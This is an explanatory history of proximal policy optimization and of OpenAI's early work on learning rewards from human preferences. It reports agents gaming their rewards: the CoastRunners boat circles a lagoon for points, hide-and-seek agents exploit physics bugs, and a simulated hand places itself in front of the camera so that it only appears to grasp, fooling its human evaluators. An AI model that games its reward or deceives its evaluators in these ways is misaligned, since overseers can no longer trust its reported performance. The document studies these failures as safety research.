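# From game and robotics reinforcement learning to PPO for human feedback at OpenAI

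## Background: PPO and rewards learned from people

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in July 2017. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. OpenAI used PPO to train agents for the video game Dota 2 and to control a robotic hand. From 2019 it also used PPO to fine-tune language models on people's judgments of their output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people who know RLHF know it through OpenAI's ChatGPT, though RLHF was often applied to control problems early on.

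### Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning's vocabulary developed around games and control. The agent is whatever acts, such as a program playing a video game. At each step it observes the state of the game (the picture on the screen), takes an action (a button press) and receives a reward (any points it has just scored). The policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability in the current state, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. A rollout is the sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by running the current policy for a number of steps.

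A language model fits the same description. Wolfe's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* treats the language model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, which changes the state by making the text longer. Many games give out points during play, but in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the reward comes only after the full response. The model gets a customer's prompt and writes a response, a second network scores the response as a whole, and the episode ends.

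A reward on its own does not show whether an action was a good one. Thirty points is a poor result from a position where the agent usually makes fifty. PPO therefore trains a value network alongside the policy, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state if the agent carries on with its current policy. (Later rewards usually count a little less than early ones, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.) The advantage of an action is the difference between two expectations:

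$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the expected future reward from state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected future reward if the agent first takes action a there. A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average in that state.

The true Q is unknown, so the algorithm estimates the advantage from rollouts. In the simplest version, it adds up the rewards from the action to the end of the rollout, adds the value network's prediction of the rewards after that, and subtracts the network's prediction from before the action. Suppose the network predicted 50 points, and the agent then collected 30 and reached a position where the network predicts another 25. Without discounting, the estimated advantage is +5. The calculation is the same for a language model. If the predicted score halfway through a summary is 0.6 and the finished summary gets 0.9, the next token has an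 estimated advantage of +0.3.

### The clipped objective

The plainest way to use these estimates is a policy gradient method, which nudges the network's weights so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. Its weakness is the size of the step. When it announced PPO, OpenAI described the dilemma: with steps that are too small, progress is hopelessly slow, and with steps that are too large, noise swamps the signal or performance collapses. Plain policy gradients also waste data, since each sample serves for a single update. The obvious economy is to train several times on the same rollout, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often produces destructively large changes in the policy. Their remedy was a new objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large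 as possible:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the weights of the policy network, which training adjusts.
- t is a time step in the rollouts, and Ê with the subscript t is the average over all the steps in the batch.
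- r_t(θ) is the probability that the new policy gives to the action at step t, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Despite the letter it has nothing to do with the reward. It equals 1 before the update begins.
- Â_t is the estimated advantage of that action.
- ε is the clip range, a setting for which Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2.
- clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) leaves r alone inside the range and replaces it with the nearest bound outside it.

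Take an action, whether a button press or a token, that had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy. Several rounds of training on the same rollout have raised it to 0.15, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +1, the first term in the formula is 1.5 and the second is 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 for any probability above 0.12, so this step no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. Nothing caps the penalty, because training has made a bad action more likely and ought to undo that. The same logic holds in the other direction, when the probability has fallen to 0.05:

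| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push up |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | push back down |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push down |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | push back up |

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20 percent, but it doesn't strictly enforce that limit. All the actions share the same weights, so updates for other timesteps can still push the change past 20 percent.

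PPO uses this formula in a loop. Several copies of the agent run the old policy for a fixed number of steps, and the program estimates the advantages. It then makes several passes over the data in small batches, updating the policy with ordinary gradient ascent. The same passes train the value network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. An optional bonus for varied behavior encourages exploration. The updated policy then becomes the old policy, and collection starts again.

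Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three training runs of a million time steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With a clip range of 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no limit on the update, it was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because training went badly wrong on one of the seven tasks. Versions that penalized large updates instead of clipping them reached 0.74 at best. Results on 49 Atari video games were more mixed. PPO scored highest on 30 games when reward was averaged over the whole of training, a measure that favors fast learners. On reward at the end of training, a more complicated algorithm called ACER scored highest on 28 games and PPO on 19. The 2017 evidence for PPO's speed and stability is therefore good, but it comes from small problems. The policy in the robotics test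 had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the results were not enough to predict how the algorithm would behave on thousands of processors or on a large language model.

PPO's main ancestor is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which maximizes the same product of ratio and advantage but without the clip. Schulman, Levine and colleagues, all then at Berkeley, proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) that a policy cannot get worse if each update maximizes that product minus a sufficiently heavy penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In practice, a penalty that heavy allows only tiny steps. TRPO therefore sets a ceiling on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Solving the resulting problem takes a linear approximation of the objective, a quadratic approximation of the ceiling and a special solver. TRPO also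 does not suit networks that contain random noise or that share weights between policy and value predictions. PPO builds the limit into the objective, so standard gradient methods are enough and a basic policy gradient program needs only a few changed lines. However, the case for the clip rests on experiments, without a proof like TRPO's.

OpenAI made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm in 2017, citing ease of use and good performance. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), on training language models with answers that a program can check, still builds on both TRPO and PPO. It starts from the TRPO guarantee and, like PPO, averages over a batch where the theory calls for the worst case.

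### Why the source of the reward does not matter to PPO

PPO's clipped objective depends on the reward only through the advantage, a number that the program computes before the update starts. PPO therefore needs only a score for what the agent did, not a formula for the reward or its derivative. That score can come from a game's point counter, a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, or another neural network.

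That last option is the reward model, a network that learns from comparison labels to score outputs as people would. Comparison labels are people's choices of the best among two or more outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They fitted the reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. This left "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", they wrote, for which one can use any algorithm that suits the domain. They used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, but not PPO, as its paper came out a month later.

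Their reward model kept learning while the policy trained, so the rewards could change. They therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before. PPO is a policy gradient method.

Reward learning matters a great deal for language because nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) presented reward learning as the way to apply reinforcement learning to tasks defined by human judgment. An organization that already had a working PPO program could keep the core of the algorithm and replace the game's score with the output of a reward model.

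This interchangeability holds mathematically but has limits in practice. A reward model is an estimate, and a policy can earn high scores from it with outputs that people would not like. Hand-written rewards have a similar defect when the rule leaves out something its author took for granted. The tasks also differ. Lambert points out that in RLHF a response does not alter the next state of any environment, since the next prompt comes from a dataset, and that the reward covers a whole response. In Dota 2 an action can affect the game for a long time afterwards, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists long time horizons and hidden information among the game's main difficulties. A single answer to a single prompt has little of either. But unlike an agent trained from scratch, a pretrained language model starts with abilities that it can lose during training. PPO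 limits each update but not the total drift over many updates, so later work on language added a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more as the policy moves further from the model it started from.

### Two lines of work at OpenAI

OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals in June of that year, under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It planned to build a household robot, an agent that could carry out complex tasks given in ordinary language, and a single agent able to play a wide variety of games. The four wrote that the projects "all have shared cores, so progress on any is likely to benefit the others". So, before they had any results to support it, the founders expected methods from games and robots to carry over to language.

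The work on games and robotics became an effort to scale up reinforcement learning. Its largest product was OpenAI Five, an agent that played Dota 2. The agent's developers attributed their success to running existing methods on thousands of GPUs for months.

The other line of work began as safety research. In December 2016 OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, warned that designers often resort to imperfect measures of what they want, and suggested human feedback as one possible remedy. Six months later *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented OpenAI's joint work with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions.

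Ten cases, some of them overlapping, trace the two lines:

- 2016–2019: agents exploit badly specified rewards, beginning with the boat-racing game CoastRunners.
- 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind train agents in Atari games and simulated robots on human preferences.
- 2017: OpenAI releases PPO in Baselines, its public code library, followed by a faster version, PPO2.
- 2016–2019: OpenAI Five learns Dota 2 and in April 2019 beats the world champions, Team OG.
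- 2017–2019: OpenAI trains the robotic hand Dactyl.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune the language model GPT-2 on human preferences.
- 2020: OpenAI applies the method to summarization.
- 2020–2021: OpenAI closes its robotics team.
- 2021–2022: OpenAI builds InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.
- 2023–2026: researchers who had worked on games and robotics take part in OpenAI's reasoning models.

PPO was first tested on simulated robots and Atari games, and Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents on human preferences without it. Dota and ChatGPT both used PPO, which makes the popular account of a direct path from one to the other plausible, but both projects may have drawn on the same earlier work. Showing that the later work took something from the earlier requires more specific evidence, such as shared authors, code reused from one project in the other, or testimony from people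 who were there.

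## CoastRunners and other exploited rewards, 2016–2019

On 21 December 2016, OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, without finishing the race. Their post suggested human feedback as a remedy for faulty rewards, which makes CoastRunners the earliest candidate for a link between OpenAI's work on games and RLHF. The proposed link is that game-playing agents showed researchers that hand-written rewards go wrong, which motivated them to learn rewards from people. The claim can be checked against dates and author lists, and several well-known exploits came too late to have prompted this work.

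### Universe and its scoreboards

OpenAI's agents played CoastRunners through Universe, a software platform that the company had released on 5 December. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), an agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it could in principle use any program that a person can. Universe launched with a thousand environments, most of them small browser games written in Flash. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience from one game to play others. Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, took the amount of work that OpenAI had put into Universe as a sign that competition in AI was moving from fixed datasets to environments and computation.

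Universe had no special access to the inside of a game, so rewards were hard to obtain. A program can read an Atari game's score from memory, but Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for that, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the number off the screen. At launch, 100 of the Flash games had a reward function. This was an easy way to turn many games into training tasks, but it also made the displayed score the agent's whole goal, regardless of what that score counted. OpenAI reported in the announcement that reinforcement learning had worked on several racing games after standard adjustments such as rescaling the reward.

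OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people would say the goal of the game is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the score doesn't directly measure progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that high scores would correlate with finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

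### Why circling beats racing

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and time runs out after 120 seconds. A racing boat hits a target every three seconds and finishes after 90 seconds, which ends its game. A circling boat follows the course for 20 seconds, turns into the lagoon, and then hits three targets in every ten-second lap.

| Time (invented example) | Score of the racing boat | Score of the circling boat |
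|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 600 | 600 |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 90 seconds | 3,000 (finishes) | 2,700 |
| 120 seconds | 3,000 | 3,600 |

In this example the circling boat earns points more slowly than the racing boat but ends with a higher score, because the racing boat can't hit any more targets once it finishes. A crash that cost the circling boat a full lap would still leave it with 3,300 points. Collisions and fires count against the agent only as far as they lower its score. In the real game, the lagoon may also have yielded points faster than the course. OpenAI reported only how the agent's score compared with those of human players and that no normal run of the course could score as high.

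The agent can end up in the lagoon without understanding any of this. Early in training it presses keys more or less at random, and occasionally it drifts in and hits a target. If the value network predicted little reward there, the estimated advantage is positive, and training makes those key presses more likely. The agent then enters more often, stays longer, and begins to hit targets that have reappeared. In the invented example, suppose the policy already races well and its value network predicts another 2,400 points at the 20-second mark. A rollout that turns off and circles until time runs out collects 3,000 instead. The turn gets an estimated advantage of +600 even though the boat never finishes the race, and the policy shifts towards turning off.

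Clark and Amodei did not name the algorithm they used, and PPO was not published until seven months later. A better algorithm would not have helped. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind review of about 60 such cases, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blamed the description of the task, not the learning method. They added that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the reward has to become more accurate as algorithms improve. They described the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. That description fits how the targets guide human players around the course, but the targets were the agent's main source of reward, and it got little or no reward for finishing.

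### Three remedies and their weaknesses

In the post, OpenAI listed three lines of research that might help, besides more care in writing rewards:

- Learning from demonstrations: the agent imitates people playing the game. Nearly all of them would finish the race, so the agent would too.
- Human feedback: people judge the quality of whole episodes, or share control with the agent. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.
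- Transfer across games: the agent trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward for a new one. Since racing games usually reward finishing, the inferred reward would as well.

Two of the three approaches, learning from demonstrations and transfer between games, grew out of Universe. The platform could record people's play, and its developers already used those recordings to give agents a sensible starting policy before reinforcement learning. They had also promised a benchmark for transfer. The third approach, human feedback, had less to do with Universe, and it was the one OpenAI later applied to language models.

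Clark and Amodei also pointed out weaknesses in these methods. An agent might learn from many racing games that leaving the road does little harm, then apply that lesson where leaving the road is disastrous. They also warned that a neural network supplying the reward may give high scores to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. This objection also applies to rewards learned from human feedback, and evidence for it arrived within six months. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), from DeepMind, described an agent that played Pong for a learned reward. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the network's reward estimates were too high in situations that nobody had judged. The agent settled on hitting the ball back and forth without end, neither winning nor losing points. Other learned rewards also had failures, including a simulated hand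 that only seemed to its human judges to be grasping an object (2017) and a version of GPT-2 that copied sentences from the articles it was supposed to summarize (2019).

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI then combined two of the remedies in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games with expert demonstrations and people's comparisons of clips. Without access to the game score, the agents beat pure imitation in seven games and played better than humans in two. The paper, which Amodei co-authored, also reports cases of agents exploiting the learned reward.

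### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

CoastRunners illustrated a problem that Amodei had already written about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) proposed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior by machine learning systems. One is reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to maximize its reward that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designers reward it for using bleach, because a clean office normally goes with heavy use of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

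The CoastRunners score closely resembles the bleach example. Hitting targets normally goes along with racing around the course, but it stopped doing so once an agent pursued only the targets. Amodei and colleagues also briefly mentioned that reinforcement learning agents already used glitches to win video games. Exploits in games were therefore familiar by the middle of 2016, and the CoastRunners post gave OpenAI a vivid example from its own work.

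The same paper discusses learned rewards, though mostly for a different reason. Amodei and colleagues covered them under "scalable oversight", which concerns goals that take people too long to judge often. A cleaning robot's true goal might be to satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting its work, but nobody can do that for every training run. They suggested, among other things, training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of judged episodes and letting it score the rest. They cited earlier work that did something similar with direct human feedback, and proposed a first test on Atari games with only a few reward signals. Their ten possible defenses against reward hacking included learning a reward function in advance and then freezing it. They noted that freezing it rules out later corrections, a weakness that the Pong agent exposed a year later.

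By June 2016 there were two arguments for learning rewards. Hand-written rewards are prone to exploits, and human judgment is too expensive to use at every step. CoastRunners is relevant only to the first argument.

The paper's six authors came from several institutions. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and only John Schulman was at OpenAI. Three of them reappear in the history of RLHF:

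| Author | June 2016 | Later work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Universe and the CoastRunners post (December 2016), the paper on human preferences (June 2017) |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | first author of the paper on human preferences (June 2017) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | first author of the PPO paper (July 2017) |

Schulman co-authored both the safety paper and the PPO paper, but the connection is weak, because PPO optimizes a faulty reward as readily as a good one. Amodei's connection is stronger. The credits for Universe list him under both the first agent results and the reinforcement learning baselines, so he had trained game agents himself. Two other Universe contributors also went on to work on learned rewards. Tom Brown, who had worked on demonstrations and on adding new games, co-authored the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Alex Ray, who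 had worked on the core software, helped write OpenAI's announcement of it.

### Which exploits came early enough

OpenAI's first work on human preferences appeared in June 2017, so only earlier exploits can have prompted it. OpenAI had described the CoastRunners exploit six months before, and there is evidence that the researchers connected the two. A New York Times article of August 2017, excerpted in SwissCognitive's *Teaching AI Systems to Behave* (2017), described Amodei and Christiano's algorithms as a way to show an agent that it must win points in CoastRunners while also moving towards the finish line. OpenAI's announcement of the preference work, which Amodei helped write, justified the work with much the same concern as the CoastRunners post, that a simple proxy for a complex goal can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior.

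Other evidence makes it unlikely that CoastRunners started the work. By December 2016 Clark and Amodei were already listing human feedback among the directions that OpenAI "is exploring", and the idea of a learned reward predictor was at least six months old. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the CoastRunners post. They cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and warnings by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell on the danger of misspecified rewards, and their own examples are a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. They also drew on research on learning from human ratings dating back to at least 2009. The DeepMind members of the team also referred readers to "Concrete Problems" for background. Worry about misspecified rewards did motivate the first work on human preferences, but it predated CoastRunners, which served as its best illustration.

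The other two exploits often described alongside CoastRunners came later. In one, from 2018, a simulated robot arm had to move a block to a target position on a table, and did so by moving the table. The reward depended on the block's position, and the designers had assumed the table would stay still. By then OpenAI had been training agents on human preferences for about a year.

In September 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game the seekers could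 not move and no agent received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The agents learned by self-play with PPO. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that they were trained on the same infrastructure as OpenAI Five and Dactyl.

No reward depended on the boxes or ramps, yet the agents learned to use them. After about 25 million games the hiders built shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues thought that this would be the last stage. After 380 million games, however, the seekers learned to surf on boxes, and the hiders began to lock every box before building. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing. The agents also found other flaws in the simulation, which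 Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed from OpenAI's announcement:

- Box surfing: a seeker climbs from a locked ramp onto a box, grabs the box and pushes itself along. The simulation lets agents apply force to themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so the box carries the seeker to the shelter.
- Endless running: without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it for good.
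- Ramp removal: hiders used errors in the physics of contact to get ramps out of the play area altogether.
- Launching: seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and shot upwards.

Of the four hide-and-seek exploits, only endless running resembles CoastRunners. Hiders who leave the area are out of sight, so they earn their reward without playing the intended game. The designers added a hand-written penalty, two years after OpenAI had begun to learn rewards from people. The other three exploits came from flaws in the simulated physics, not in the reward. A seeker surfing on a box does find the hiders, and Baker and colleagues counted box surfing both as one of their six stages of emerging strategy and as an exploit. They proposed better environments as a remedy, not human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues treat simulator bugs and bad rewards as related because in both cases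 the designer has assumed something false about the task, but comparison labels on the agents' behavior would not have fixed the physics.

None of the hide-and-seek paper's seven authors had worked on the 2017 paper about human preferences, though one of them, Igor Mordatch, had commented on a draft of it. Baker and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" when they discussed their agents' exploits, so in this case the safety research influenced the work on games.

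## Learning from human preferences in Atari and simulated robots, 2017

On 12 June 2017, Christiano and colleagues posted the first version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper with DeepMind that began OpenAI's published work on human feedback. The experiments used standard reinforcement learning tasks, Atari games and simulated robots, but the researchers and their motivation came from safety research.

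### A safety team of two

OpenAI had about 55 employees in July 2017, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano. Amodei described the team in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview with Wiblin (2017) for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and said a third person would join within weeks. A physicist by training, he had joined OpenAI about a year earlier. By November, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) listed him as team lead for safety research. Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he then worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

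Tom Brown was the third OpenAI author. The other three authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. Leike later moved to OpenAI.

*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a July conversation with him, gives Amodei's reasons for the work. He divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. He said researchers had focused mostly on prediction and action, because tasks such as recognizing handwriting or winning at Go have goals that are easy to state. If research on goals kept lagging, people might build very capable systems with little experience of specifying what those systems should do. Amodei also thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, since experiments on present-day problems show whether an idea works.

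That second opinion helps to explain why a safety project ran on video games. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's general agenda was reinforcement learning across many environments, so a method that supplied rewards to reinforcement learning agents was immediately useful to the company. He had also hoped to use Universe, the platform behind the CoastRunners experiment, as a test bed for safety. By July 2017 OpenAI was emphasizing Universe less, because its agents had to run asynchronously, which made training difficult. The preference experiments instead used OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks that included Atari games and robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

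### Three processes at once

The method has two parts to train, a policy and a reward model, which Christiano and colleagues called a reward predictor. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sends them to a person, who chooses one clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
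3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons.

The policy's new behavior provides new clips for people to compare, their comparisons change the reward model, and the changed reward model affects what the policy learns next. These processes run asynchronously.

At the start the agent moved at random. A quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks came from this untrained policy, as did the first 500 in Atari. Afterwards the researchers collected labels at a falling rate. They needed a reasonable reward model early on, but they also had to save some comparisons for situations that only a better agent would reach.

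The program trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs to get the reward. To choose which pairs to show people, it drew about ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

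They also removed clues that might have revealed the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch, since a network could have learned to read it. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the ending would have signaled to the agent that falling was bad.

### From choices to a reward

A person judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, bridges the gap:

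$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

- σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, each a sequence of observations o and actions a.
- r̂ is the reward model's output for a single step, and the sum adds it up over the clip.
- P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

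If the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second, the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or about a 73 percent chance that the person prefers the first clip. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since adding 100 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predicted results. The comparisons therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and the program rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trained on them.

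Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in the second clip and lowers them in the first. If the person marks a tie, training moves the two totals closer together. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

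A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip determined the preference. A total reward of 2.0 could come from 25 slightly good steps or one excellent one. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of steps that appear more often in preferred clips. In Pong, these might be the frames in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the answer was random. This lowers the 73 percent in the example to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 percent, which limits how much one contractor's mistake can distort the reward model.

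### Results on tasks with a known score

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which agents learning from preferences never saw. This made it possible to compare training on people's choices, training on synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Who gave them | Result |
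|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, with an author for two tasks | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | From better than ordinary reinforcement learning to failure |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | The authors | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running on one leg | 800 | The authors | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
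| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The authors | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected this was because the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually leads to success, which makes a task easier to learn. People could also reward such behavior through their labels. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the bonus for standing in the original reward.

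Atari was harder. With synthetic labels, agents came near the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, but never came near it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels usually did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. The exception was the racing game Enduro, where random exploration rarely gets past another car. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent beat the standard algorithm. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because the game's one- to two-second clips are hard to judge. Leike and colleagues reported in DeepMind's announcement that the system had failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

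These results are good evidence that a reward model can recover a goal from comparisons, but weaker evidence about human judgment. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, and the contractors were largely passing on a goal that someone else had defined. They had a written guide to what counted as good, such as moving the robot's center to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker.

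The backflip is a better test of the method because nobody had a reward function for it. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the 900 comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which rewarded backward rotation, height and other quantities. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained from comparisons. This evidence is limited, because the people who gave the comparisons had designed the method and the evidence of success was a video.

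The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about half a percent of that. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about \$25. They concluded that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of labels. Leike and colleagues disagreed somewhat, writing that the number of pairs, then in the hundreds or thousands, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

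Patel, another podcast host, has introduced Christiano as having led the invention of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues claimed less, tracing their basic approach to Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had used preferences on much simpler control problems in 2012. They credited their way of asking for preferences to Aaron Wilson and colleagues, from the same year. They described their own contribution as making human feedback work affordably with deep reinforcement learning.

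### Labels from the start of training only

To test which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time, using synthetic labels. Collecting all the comparisons at the beginning did the most harm. A reward model fitted only to early clips captures only part of the true reward, and the policy maximizes that part. In Pong, the agent ended up in endless rallies because its reward model penalized losing points but gave little reward for winning them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

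Clips worked much better than single frames. People needed a moment to understand even a short scene, so a slightly longer clip gave more information for nearly the same effort. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to choices between clips worked much better than fitting it to each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In Atari, where the program reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus one, neither approach was consistently better. The main reason for using comparisons was that people answered more consistently when comparing clips than when scoring them.

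### The hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's announcement includes another failure that is not in the paper. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators judged it through a camera, and the flat picture gave them little sense of depth. The agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge distance.

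In the Pong rallies, the reward model was wrong about situations that nobody had judged, and further labels would have corrected it. With the hand, people had judged the clips and preferred the wrong ones, so the reward model accurately learned their mistake, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced it. The fix worked because somebody noticed the trick and could improve the view. OpenAI warned more generally that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behavior looks like.

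### Adding demonstrations in 2018

The collaboration continued with a 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues. Four of the authors, including Leike and Legg, were at DeepMind, and two, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, were at OpenAI. The paper addressed two weaknesses of learning from preferences. People convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour this way, and they can't reward a good move that the agent never makes. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on preferences alone made no progress.

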